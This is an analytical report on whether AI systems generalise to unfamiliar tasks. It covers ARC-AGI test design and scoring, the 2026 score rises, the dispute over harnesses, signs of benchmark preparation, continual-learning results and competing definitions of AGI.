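A refinement loop needs a signal that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. With the coloured bars, a model could check its attempts against three exact answers, but a model revising a draft contract has no such answers and may have only its own judgement to go on. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the refinement harnesses they had seen were each specific to one domain. More general harnesses would still need a verifier or an environment that returns feedback.

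A model may fail to learn the right lesson even from a clear signal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models sometimes completed a level but could not use that success to identify which actions had been correct. In other cases they knew what an action had done but drew the wrong general rule from it. They also mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew from training, so wide training coverage can lead a model to a wrong first hypothesis.

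*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) traces one such mistake. In the game LS20, a player steps on tiles to change a key until it matches a goal. A model stepped on a white plus, which turned the key, but wrongly concluded that it had collected the plus. The goal would now open either way, so walking to it could not reveal the error. The model corrected itself nine replies later. In 9 of 18 human plays, the player turned the key again before going to the goal, which gave them another chance to see what the tile did.

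More evidence does not always correct a mistake. Aioanei and colleagues compared cheap and expensive plays of the same eight levels. In the expensive plays of six levels, the model worked out a useful rule but then misinterpreted evidence that its own tools had returned. At one decision point, the model took the right next step in 2 of 32 replies without help, in none of 16 when told to check its evidence, and in 8 of 16 when told the fact it had missed. A harness can supply the missed fact only if it can identify which fact matters.

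A model can sometimes recover from a bad start because its replies vary by chance. The researchers took four failed plays, restored each to a chosen point, and let the model continue ten times from there. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations without help. A single successful retry with a new prompt or tool is therefore weak evidence that the change fixed the problem.

ARC-AGI-3 gives higher scores to players who use fewer actions, so each experiment lowers the score unless it saves actions later. In three of four model plays of LS20, the model walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. Testing rules also takes time. When Aioanei and colleagues fine-tuned a model to test its rules, it tested them far more often but completed fewer unfamiliar levels within the same time limits.

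Some exploration cannot be undone. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) gives agents a task in which reading a record can lock something they could otherwise still change. In one version, each record comes with a note on what reading it will lock. An agent that habitually reads everything before acting would lose options on this task. The problem is worse for physical systems, since a car cannot safely test the depth of floodwater by driving into it.

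Finally, an agent may learn something useful and then lose it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history once its context window was full. By September, ARC Prize's standard harness for official tests also let a model carry forward notes of its choice. These measures help an agent finish its current game but do not by themselves make it better at the next one.

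### Continual learning

Continual learning means learning from a sequence of tasks or contexts while keeping the abilities gained earlier. If developers train a network on each new context in turn, it often gets worse at the old ones, because the new training changes parameters that the old abilities depended on. Researchers call this forgetting. Retraining on all the old data can prevent it, but there may be too much of it to store.

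Continual learning methods, which limit forgetting, already work on some narrow problems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested them on maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, which introduced new product configurations while older ones remained in operation. Over five years there were 25 configurations, and the machines produced too much sensor data to store and retrain on repeatedly. Continual learning lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with other approaches, including ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. However, the task stayed the same and only the context changed.

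General-purpose agents face the harder problem of learning new kinds of task, and the results are much less encouraging. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave AI systems a stream of 200 grid problems based on 25 rules. Each rule returned several times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid. A system could request solved examples, with a penalty of one point for each example, one for each wrong answer and 16 for each failed problem.

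After the stream, the researchers tested each system on new grids for the same 25 rules and on 100 unseen tasks. They compared its spending with that of an identical system whose memory they had wiped before every problem. If the wiped system spent ten points and the other spent four, experience had saved 60%. They used two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash:

| What the system kept | Familiar rules, Qwen | Familiar rules, GLM | Unseen tasks, Qwen | Unseen tasks, GLM |
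|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Solved examples it had bought | 37% | 44% | −1% | −2% |
| One tested program per rule | 65% | 81% | 3% | 5% |
| Notes in an ordinary agent harness | −1% | 25% | −1% | 0% |
| Notes, with expert instructions | 3% | 74% | About 0% | 7% |
| Weights trained to imitate GLM | 57% | – | 29% | – |

Only the 29% is a clear saving on unseen tasks. The others are small enough to be due to chance.

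The agents' own notes saved less than a simple store of the examples they had already obtained, partly because of the harness. GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but the harness showed it only six stored entries at the start of each problem, selected before the task was known. GLM saw the relevant rule on only 40 of 154 returns. When the instructions told GLM to write, test, save and reuse a program for each task, its saving on familiar rules rose to 74%. The model could therefore use stored knowledge well when told exactly what to store.

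Notes of either kind gave no measurable help with unseen tasks, even though many of the rules shared building blocks. Training the weights did help, and after the stream the trained Qwen model solved about half of the 100 unseen tasks, compared with 18 for the untrained model in the same harness. Some of this gain came from learning to use the harness, since the untrained model had solved 31 tasks in a simpler set-up without it. Variety also contributed. When two users with different tasks shared one system, it trained on 50 rules instead of 25, and the saving on unseen tasks rose from 29% to 40%. Sharing the system among four users brought no further gain.

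Most of these experiments used small models on the easiest version of the puzzles, and Lenton and colleagues expect that stronger models may be better at selecting what to store. Even so, the results show a limitation of the test-time training that did well in the ARC Prize contests. The strongest systems that used it on ARC-AGI-1 adapted their weights to the test puzzles and then discarded the changes, so nothing carried over to later tasks.

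Keeping the changes is difficult for a different reason. Qwen learned by imitating a stronger model that had received expert instructions, and the researchers' attempts to train it without such a teacher failed. In a context that is new to everyone, there may be no such teacher.

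## Testing systems on tasks they could not prepare for

A high score on a test can come from thorough preparation as well as from an ability to learn. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by programming in the solution or training on enough examples, without the system having to cope with anything new. In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns instead. He defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*). He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop, and the foundation's tests attempt to put this definition into practice.

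### Chollet's formula

In slightly simplified form, the measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × θ × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill the system reaches on a task, and w is the importance the tester attaches to the task. (The full version also averages over the sets of training data the system could have learned from.) The other three terms compare the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long.

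Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the 1,000 bits that a programmer would still have to write after being given the shortest program that fits all the training examples. For the photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, that program would probably check only the colour of the ground. It would be little help with a cow on a beach, so GD is high. If the training examples covered every situation, the shortest program that fits them would already be the solution, and GD would be zero.

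P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies. E stands for experience, the share that the system obtains from data as it learns. Here are invented values for two learners that start with the same knowledge and end with the same skill:

| Training data | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A few examples | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
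| Examples of almost every situation | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The extra data lowers the second learner's result by raising E and by shrinking GD, since hardly anything in the task is still new. On this view, a system that scores highly because it had unlimited data shows little intelligence. Chollet also defines a stricter version of GD that leaves out whatever the starting state supplies, so a system with a hand-written solution scores zero too.

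Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task and researchers cannot directly determine how much of a solution a trained network already holds. The tester also has to choose the tasks. Chollet argues that no learner can do well on every conceivable problem, so intelligence is meaningful only relative to some range of tasks. He proposes using the range that people can handle. Even people are specialised. They are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but bad at finding the longest.

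### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

A practical test must be designed to limit preparation. The grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published with the formula, require only basic knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as what an object is. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few solved examples, which keeps P and E low and GD high.

The puzzles were difficult for AI for five years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, rising from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles.

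ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but puzzles that require longer chains of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds for each puzzle, compared with 30 for the older ones. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that a version of o3 scored about 3%, while the average person scored 60%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third test, which replaces puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or selects a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player receives no instructions and has to work out what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning.

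Every game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", so that cultural knowledge would not help players. They also tested the games with random moves for up to a million steps to make sure that luck alone could not complete any level beyond the first.

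They used a practical rule for novelty based on program length, an idea from Chollet's formula. Suppose one program solves game A and another solves game B. If a single program can solve both games and is at most half as long as those two programs combined, the games are too similar.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its contest. It made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with earlier ARC puzzles.

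### What "100% solvable by humans" means

To test whether people could play the games, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game on their first try.

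Typical players did much worse than that. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of 14 completed another. Across all 25, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, even though the public games are the easier ones.

### The action-efficiency score

Players earn points for completing a level in few actions. Let h be the human baseline for a level, in actions, and a the number of actions that the AI system takes. The score for a completed level is

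(h / a)²

and an uncompleted level scores zero. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In practice ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline, to save money. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts once and the fifth counts five times, so the weights add up to 15. Here is an invented game in which the system fails on the last level:

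| Level and weight | Human baseline | AI system's actions | Level score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 5 | 60 | Not completed | 0% |

The game score is (1 × 115% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25% + 4 × 100%) / 15, or 52.7%. A second limit caps the game score at 10/15, or 66.7%, when the system completes only these four levels, so that very efficient play on some levels cannot make up for unfinished ones. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

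On level 1, the system beat the baseline by enough to reach the 115% cap. The text of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper caps the level score at 115%, but its formula caps the ratio h / a at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. Using the formula's cap in this example would raise the game score by only about one point.

Published accounts also disagree about the human baseline, because ARC Prize changed it. At launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. On April 14, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player among those who completed the level, and raised the cap from 100% to 115%. Under the old rule, one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, so they explain almost none of the later rise.

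In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 argued that the scoring guarantees high human scores and penalises anything below human level, making the test close to pass-or-fail. The criticism about human scores is fair. The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, and OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. An advertisement that compares 100% for humans with less than 1% for AI therefore exaggerates the gap. Still, 48% is far above the AI scores of that spring. Later models scored at many points between 0% and 100%, so the test is not close to pass-or-fail in practice.

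### From under 1% to 100%

The scores of leading models on the semi-private games rose very quickly, mostly between July and September. The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of official scores:

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---:|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
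| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

In May, ARC Prize examined 160 replays from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. The three failures already described were common: wrong general rules, false analogies with known games, and levels completed without understanding.

In one game, Opus identified that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never inferred that a player must turn the container the right way before dipping it. GPT-5.5 treated LS20, the game about matching a key to a goal, as if it were the arcade game Breakout.

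In another game, Opus wrongly thought that clicking moved its character instantly to the chosen spot. The first level could be completed despite this mistake, and Opus finished it in 37 actions. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept a version of the same theory and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game. The weights of the game's seven levels add up to 28, so even a perfect first level would have earned only 1/28, or 3.6%.

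The two models tended to fail differently. Opus settled on a theory quickly and acted on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept considering others and did not turn it into a plan. (ARC Prize had to study GPT-5.5's thinking in separate runs, because the model did not return its reasoning in the official test.)

Four months later, Astra did what these models had failed to do. According to ARC Prize, it turned each game into a compact set of symbols and rules. In a game with extending arms, for example, it noted the length of each arm, the coordinates of the controls and the order in which to change the lengths. When ARC Prize also let it write and run programs, Astra built tools for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against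 what happened.

Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to still need much more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

### Why one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra's 99.9% score depended on the harness. With ARC Prize's standard harness, it scored at most 62.7%. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score.

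OpenAI had described the cause in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The model generates private reasoning before it replies, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans or insights that led to those moves, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 frames. Some levels take 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model reached the end.

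OpenAI changed both settings: it kept the private reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then adopted a second official set-up, the provider adapter, which lets a model use its own company's tools for managing a long history. It tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

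| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affected scores with the adapter but made a large difference with the standard harness, except that Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. That would fit OpenAI's account. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort setting because the model did not have to repeat its work.

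OpenAI argues that researchers should compare models under the settings its own products use, since those show how the models perform in practice. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games even under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes the figures from both setups.

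The adapter figure is more appropriate for comparing models with people, because human testers remembered their own thoughts between moves and did not have to rely on written notes alone. The adapter is also not specific to these games, since OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and its coding agent. It is harder to choose a figure for comparing models with each other, because the two set-ups produce different rankings. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra leads when the adapter is used.

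The often-reported rise from under 1% to 100% in 2026 therefore reflects both a better model and a better set-up. Under the standard harness alone, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months, which is still a very large gain.

Harnesses that people design for particular games can raise scores sharply on some games and not at all on others. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games, and ARC Prize tried it on the rest. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. By July, a harness from Zeng and colleagues had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from an official 13.3% to 95%. Neither model's weights changed, so these results show that the models could already do much of the reasoning once people had supplied a good method. Because the method came from people, ARC Prize keeps such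 scores on a separate list and warns against treating them as evidence of progress towards AGI.

### Signs of preparation

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives one piece of evidence that models had practised on material like the private grid puzzles. ARC files store each colour as a digit. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

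This shows that the model had trained on ARC material, but not that this material included the test puzzles. The colour code appears in public files, so a model could easily learn it by accident. A company that prepared deliberately could go much further, because a computer can check solutions automatically. It could have a model invent puzzles and solve them, keep the solutions that pass the check, train on the reasoning, and repeat. After millions of such puzzles, a new one might be little more than another example of a familiar kind. In Chollet's formula, that practice would raise P and lower GD, but the published score would not reflect either change.

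Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are consistent with ARC Prize's view that this kind of practice, deliberate or not, helped models on both earlier tests. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If their scores on the earlier tests had reflected a general ability to learn new tasks, these models should have done better on the games.

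However, the gap could have other causes. The games require exploration and a long memory, which the puzzles do not, and a harness that discards reasoning could explain part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap in July, scoring 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on the games. Changing two settings nearly tripled its score on the public games.

No comparable evidence shows why Astra did so well. Its developers could not have trained it on the semi-private games without a leak, and those games differ from the public ones by design. But a company that wanted a high score could build thousands of similar games, with grids, hidden goals and levels, and train a model on them. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it "to the extent possible". It cannot inspect a company's training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model learns any new game quickly or has practised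 extensively on games of this type.

The rapid rise in scores could reflect either general improvement or targeted practice. Scores stayed below 1% from March to May and reached 99.9% in early September. Models improved in many areas during that time, but the games had also become a well-known target. Several companies passed 97% within about two months of each other, which makes a single leak unlikely but does not rule out similar practice at each company.

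### What the score leaves out

Action efficiency measures only one part of what Chollet's formula counts as preparation, the experience a player gains through its moves within a game. Astra needed fewer moves than most people who completed the levels, but the score leaves out everything it learned before the game began. A person also starts with a lifetime of experience, but Astra had learned from most of the public internet and an unknown number of practice games. Matching people on action efficiency is therefore a weaker result than matching them on skill-acquisition efficiency, which also accounts for this earlier learning.

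The score also ignores the cost of computing. Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. This difference is of limited importance because the cost of computing tends to fall and Chollet's formula does not include it. But a system that considers far more possibilities between moves can avoid some of the moves a person would make just to see what happens.

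Real tasks also differ from the games in ways that make them harder. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and one observation can settle a question. Each game has a fixed goal, and the screen shows when the player has reached it. A player can usually undo a move or restart a level. In a sepsis ward, the same treatment can have different results in similar patients, and doctors cannot start over. ARC Prize describes its games as having "a tightly bounded scope and format" and says they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

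Before the scores rose, Chollet said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect result would not prove that AGI had arrived. In September, consistent with both statements, it called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation and a step change in what leading models can do, but did not claim that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize had stated this limit in advance, so it had not changed its standard in response to the result.

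The result rules out one simple explanation of what AI lacks. In April, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributed the low scores partly to limits in exploring, revising hypotheses and planning under uncertainty. Several models can now do all of these well enough to play unfamiliar games efficiently. These games do not test whether the models can do the same in settings with no clear goal, no reliable feedback and no reset.

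The history of the ARC-AGI series is a reason for caution about both high and low scores. Success on one test has so far been a poor guide to success on the next. After o3 succeeded on ARC-AGI-1, a version of it scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5.6 Sol mastered ARC-AGI-2 but struggled with the games in ARC-AGI-3. However, low first scores partly reflect how the tests are designed, because ARC Prize chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. The gap between people and AI has also closed faster each time, in about five years on ARC-AGI-1, a little over one year on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

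### The 2026 contest and the plan for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize's annual contest is a stricter test than its list of commercial models. Contestants must run their systems offline, so leaks are less of a concern because a system cannot send private puzzles to a company's servers. Hardware and running time are also limited. Frieder, for example, had 12 hours on four modest graphics cards for the grid puzzles and nine hours on one larger card for the games. Winners must publish their code.

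The foundation announced the 2026 results on December 4. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the grid-puzzle track with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner. Three other teams passed 85%, the threshold no one had reached in the two previous contests. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

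Tufa Labs won the games track with 72.56%, and the track's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. In the winning paper, a team led by Alexis Fox gave a model a record of everything it had seen and done, which the model could search by writing code. Like the provider adapter, this addresses the problem of a model forgetting its past.

These systems were built for the contest, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than a commercial model's would be. They do show that open models on modest hardware are not far behind the leading companies' models on the puzzles. One entry also gives evidence of how much prior training the puzzles require: a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A year earlier, the contest's winning team had used a model with four billion parameters to score 24% on the private set.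 The two sets of puzzles differ, but a small network without broad knowledge has clearly become competitive with much larger recent ones.

ARC-AGI-2 is nearly solved, and 2026 was the last year of its contest. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal writes that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. The organisers distinguish this from working through formally stated open problems. They accept that AI can now do the latter, and cite the 2026 proofs concerning the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis.

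A test of invention will be harder to score than a game. A game's designers know its goal and can count a player's moves, but a new idea has no known answer to check it against. Human judges are an imperfect substitute, because even experienced researchers often disagreed about the safety proposals in *TASTE*. ARC Prize would also need a new human baseline, since ten members of the public can show that a game is solvable but may not invent anything in 20 minutes.

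## Is generalisation the main thing missing from general intelligence?

ARC Prize's plan to test invention next reflects the view that the best models can already adapt to unfamiliar tasks, so something else must separate them from general intelligence. Other researchers think that models still generalise far worse than people, and that most of their remaining weaknesses follow from this. Their critics object to different parts of this argument.

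### The argument and its critics

General intelligence includes coping with situations that nobody listed in advance. Training gives a system enough evidence to act correctly in only some of the situations it will meet. A system that can't act correctly beyond this coverage will fail in some of the others, so it remains narrow however many tasks it has mastered.

That much follows, but it does not describe any actual system. To conclude that generalisation is the main thing missing from today's AI, we must add that today's models do stop roughly where their coverage stops, and that no other gap matters as much. Critics can reject any of the four claims:

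| Claim | Critics who reject it |
|---|---|
| General intelligence includes coping with unlisted situations | People who define it by the work a system can do |
| Training covers only some situations | People who expect very broad training to leave few that matter |
| Today's models stop where their coverage stops | People who point to new proofs and to success in unfamiliar games |
| No other gap matters as much | People who put memory, reliability or invention first |

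The claim about today's models is hard to test while their training data are secret, and whether it is true also depends on what we count as covered. For example, training had probably not covered the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games that GPT-6 Astra mastered, but it may well have covered the broader skill of working out such rules.

### Which definitions require generalisation

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The agent's score is

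Σ 2^(−K) × V

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in.

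This makes generalisation central, since no one can prepare an agent for infinitely many environments one by one. The weights add up to no more than one, so a long enough finite list of simple environments contains nearly all of the total weight. In principle, an agent prepared only for that list could come close to the best possible score. In practice, the list would be impossibly long, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. As with Chollet's measure, nobody can calculate the score of a real system, but unlike Chollet's, Legg and Hutter's formula makes no deduction for prior knowledge or experience.

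*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by Google DeepMind researchers including Legg, takes a more practical approach and grades systems on performance and breadth. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaFold received the top grade in a narrow field. A Competent AGI must reach the median across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 the researchers placed ChatGPT one level below that. Developers could meet most of this definition by covering tasks one at a time, and only the requirement to learn new skills makes generalisation necessary.

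*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a psychological theory of human abilities, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gives each an equal share of the score. The ability closest to generalisation is on-the-spot reasoning, which is solving new problems without relying on learned procedures. It counts for 10%, so a system with none of it could score 90%, though it would still fall short of AGI. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored under 60% overall, and its largest single gap was in storing new long-term memories, where it scored zero.

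OpenAI's charter takes a fourth approach and defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company could meet this definition by training a system for thousands of jobs in turn, so long as the work stayed the same. Since work changes, the system would need to generalise or be retrained constantly to keep meeting it. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. An unchanged system could therefore become an AGI because the labour market changed.

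Commentators also disagree about whether to judge a model alone or together with its memory and tools. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that people rely on notebooks, calculators and institutions too. That supports counting ordinary tools, but a harness that human experts write for one task is closer to telling someone how to do it.

### The case that models learn worse than people

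Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, has made the best-known recent case that generalisation is the main thing missing. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental.

Sutskever asked why models of the time did very well on hard tests but made baffling errors in ordinary use. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second, and could alternate between the two indefinitely. His explanation combined weak generalisation with the way companies choose training tasks. Developers must decide what a model will practise in reinforcement learning, and Sutskever suspected that they often took inspiration from the tests on which they wanted good scores.

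Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, only more so. The analogy fits the distinction between skill and learning ability, but he offered no measurement to support it.

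Patel split the problem into two questions: why models need so much more data than people, and why they are so much harder to teach. A senior researcher can train a junior one by talking and showing work, without writing a curriculum of scored tasks. Part of Sutskever's answer was that people have a good value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas the simplest reinforcement learning gives no signal until the game is over. Similarly, a teenager learning to drive can tell when they are driving badly without an instructor scoring them, and may be ready to drive after about ten hours.

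One reply is that evolution did the training. Human ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so a learner driver already has excellent vision. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He argues that if people learn those well too, they probably just have a better way of learning.

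This inference is reasonable but not secure. Mathematics and programming draw on older abilities, such as language, counting and a sense of space, which evolution could have shaped. People also study mathematics for a decade or more with teachers who mark their work. Sutskever acknowledges that neurons may do more computing than scientists assume, which could make the human advantage harder to copy.

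Language gives a more measurable comparison. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, estimates that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is several hundred thousand times Frank's upper estimate.

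The ratio exaggerates the difference, because Llama 3 learned much that toddlers don't, including law, chemistry and dozens of languages. A fairer test trains a model on about as many words as a child receives. Frank says GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator". Even in this test, the child has advantages besides a better learning method. It sees and touches the things people talk about, it can ask for what it wants, and it starts with an evolved brain. The comparison therefore shows that current training uses words very inefficiently, but not how much of the gap a better algorithm could close.

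Data efficiency and generalisation are also separate abilities. A system might need a huge amount of training and then handle almost anything, or it might learn a narrow task from a few examples and do nothing else. The two abilities are still linked, because a learner that draws more from each example needs fewer examples to cover a given range of situations.

On the day of Astra's release, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He welcomed its use of explicit symbols and rules, which he had recommended for nearly a decade, but wrote that nobody knew how robust the ability was and called this "THE key question". He expected the model to perform best in fields with checkable answers and to have many problems with open-ended real tasks. Users' later troubles with GPT-6.2 Astra fit this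 forecast, though a fault in that model's rewards could also explain them.

### Could broad training be enough?

Training can prepare a system for situations it did not include. The transformers that learned linear rules and the household robots that ran π0.5 both handled new cases once their training was varied enough. If general-purpose models pass similar thresholds in most fields, their training examples will still cover only some situations, but that will limit the models far less.

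This is possible, and supporters of larger models have always hoped that progress would work roughly this way. But nobody has found such a threshold for ordinary work or knows how to look for one. Training also cannot cover events that happen after it ends, so a model must at least be able to find out about them and act on what it finds.

Another reply is that people are no more general than this. They too depend on experience, and a brilliant lawyer cannot perform surgery. Sutskever agrees, saying that "a human being is not an AGI" because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning throughout life. He thinks the term AGI arose as a reaction to "narrow AI" and misled researchers into imagining a finished system that could already do every job. He would rather aim for something like an extremely able 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

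That reply counts against definitions based on a list of abilities, but it does not weaken the case for generalisation, since a lawyer who retrained as a surgeon would use generalisation to do it.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) that all learning algorithms have the same average error rate on inputs absent from their training data, if every possible way of assigning right answers to inputs is counted equally. People sometimes cite this result as proof that general intelligence is impossible.

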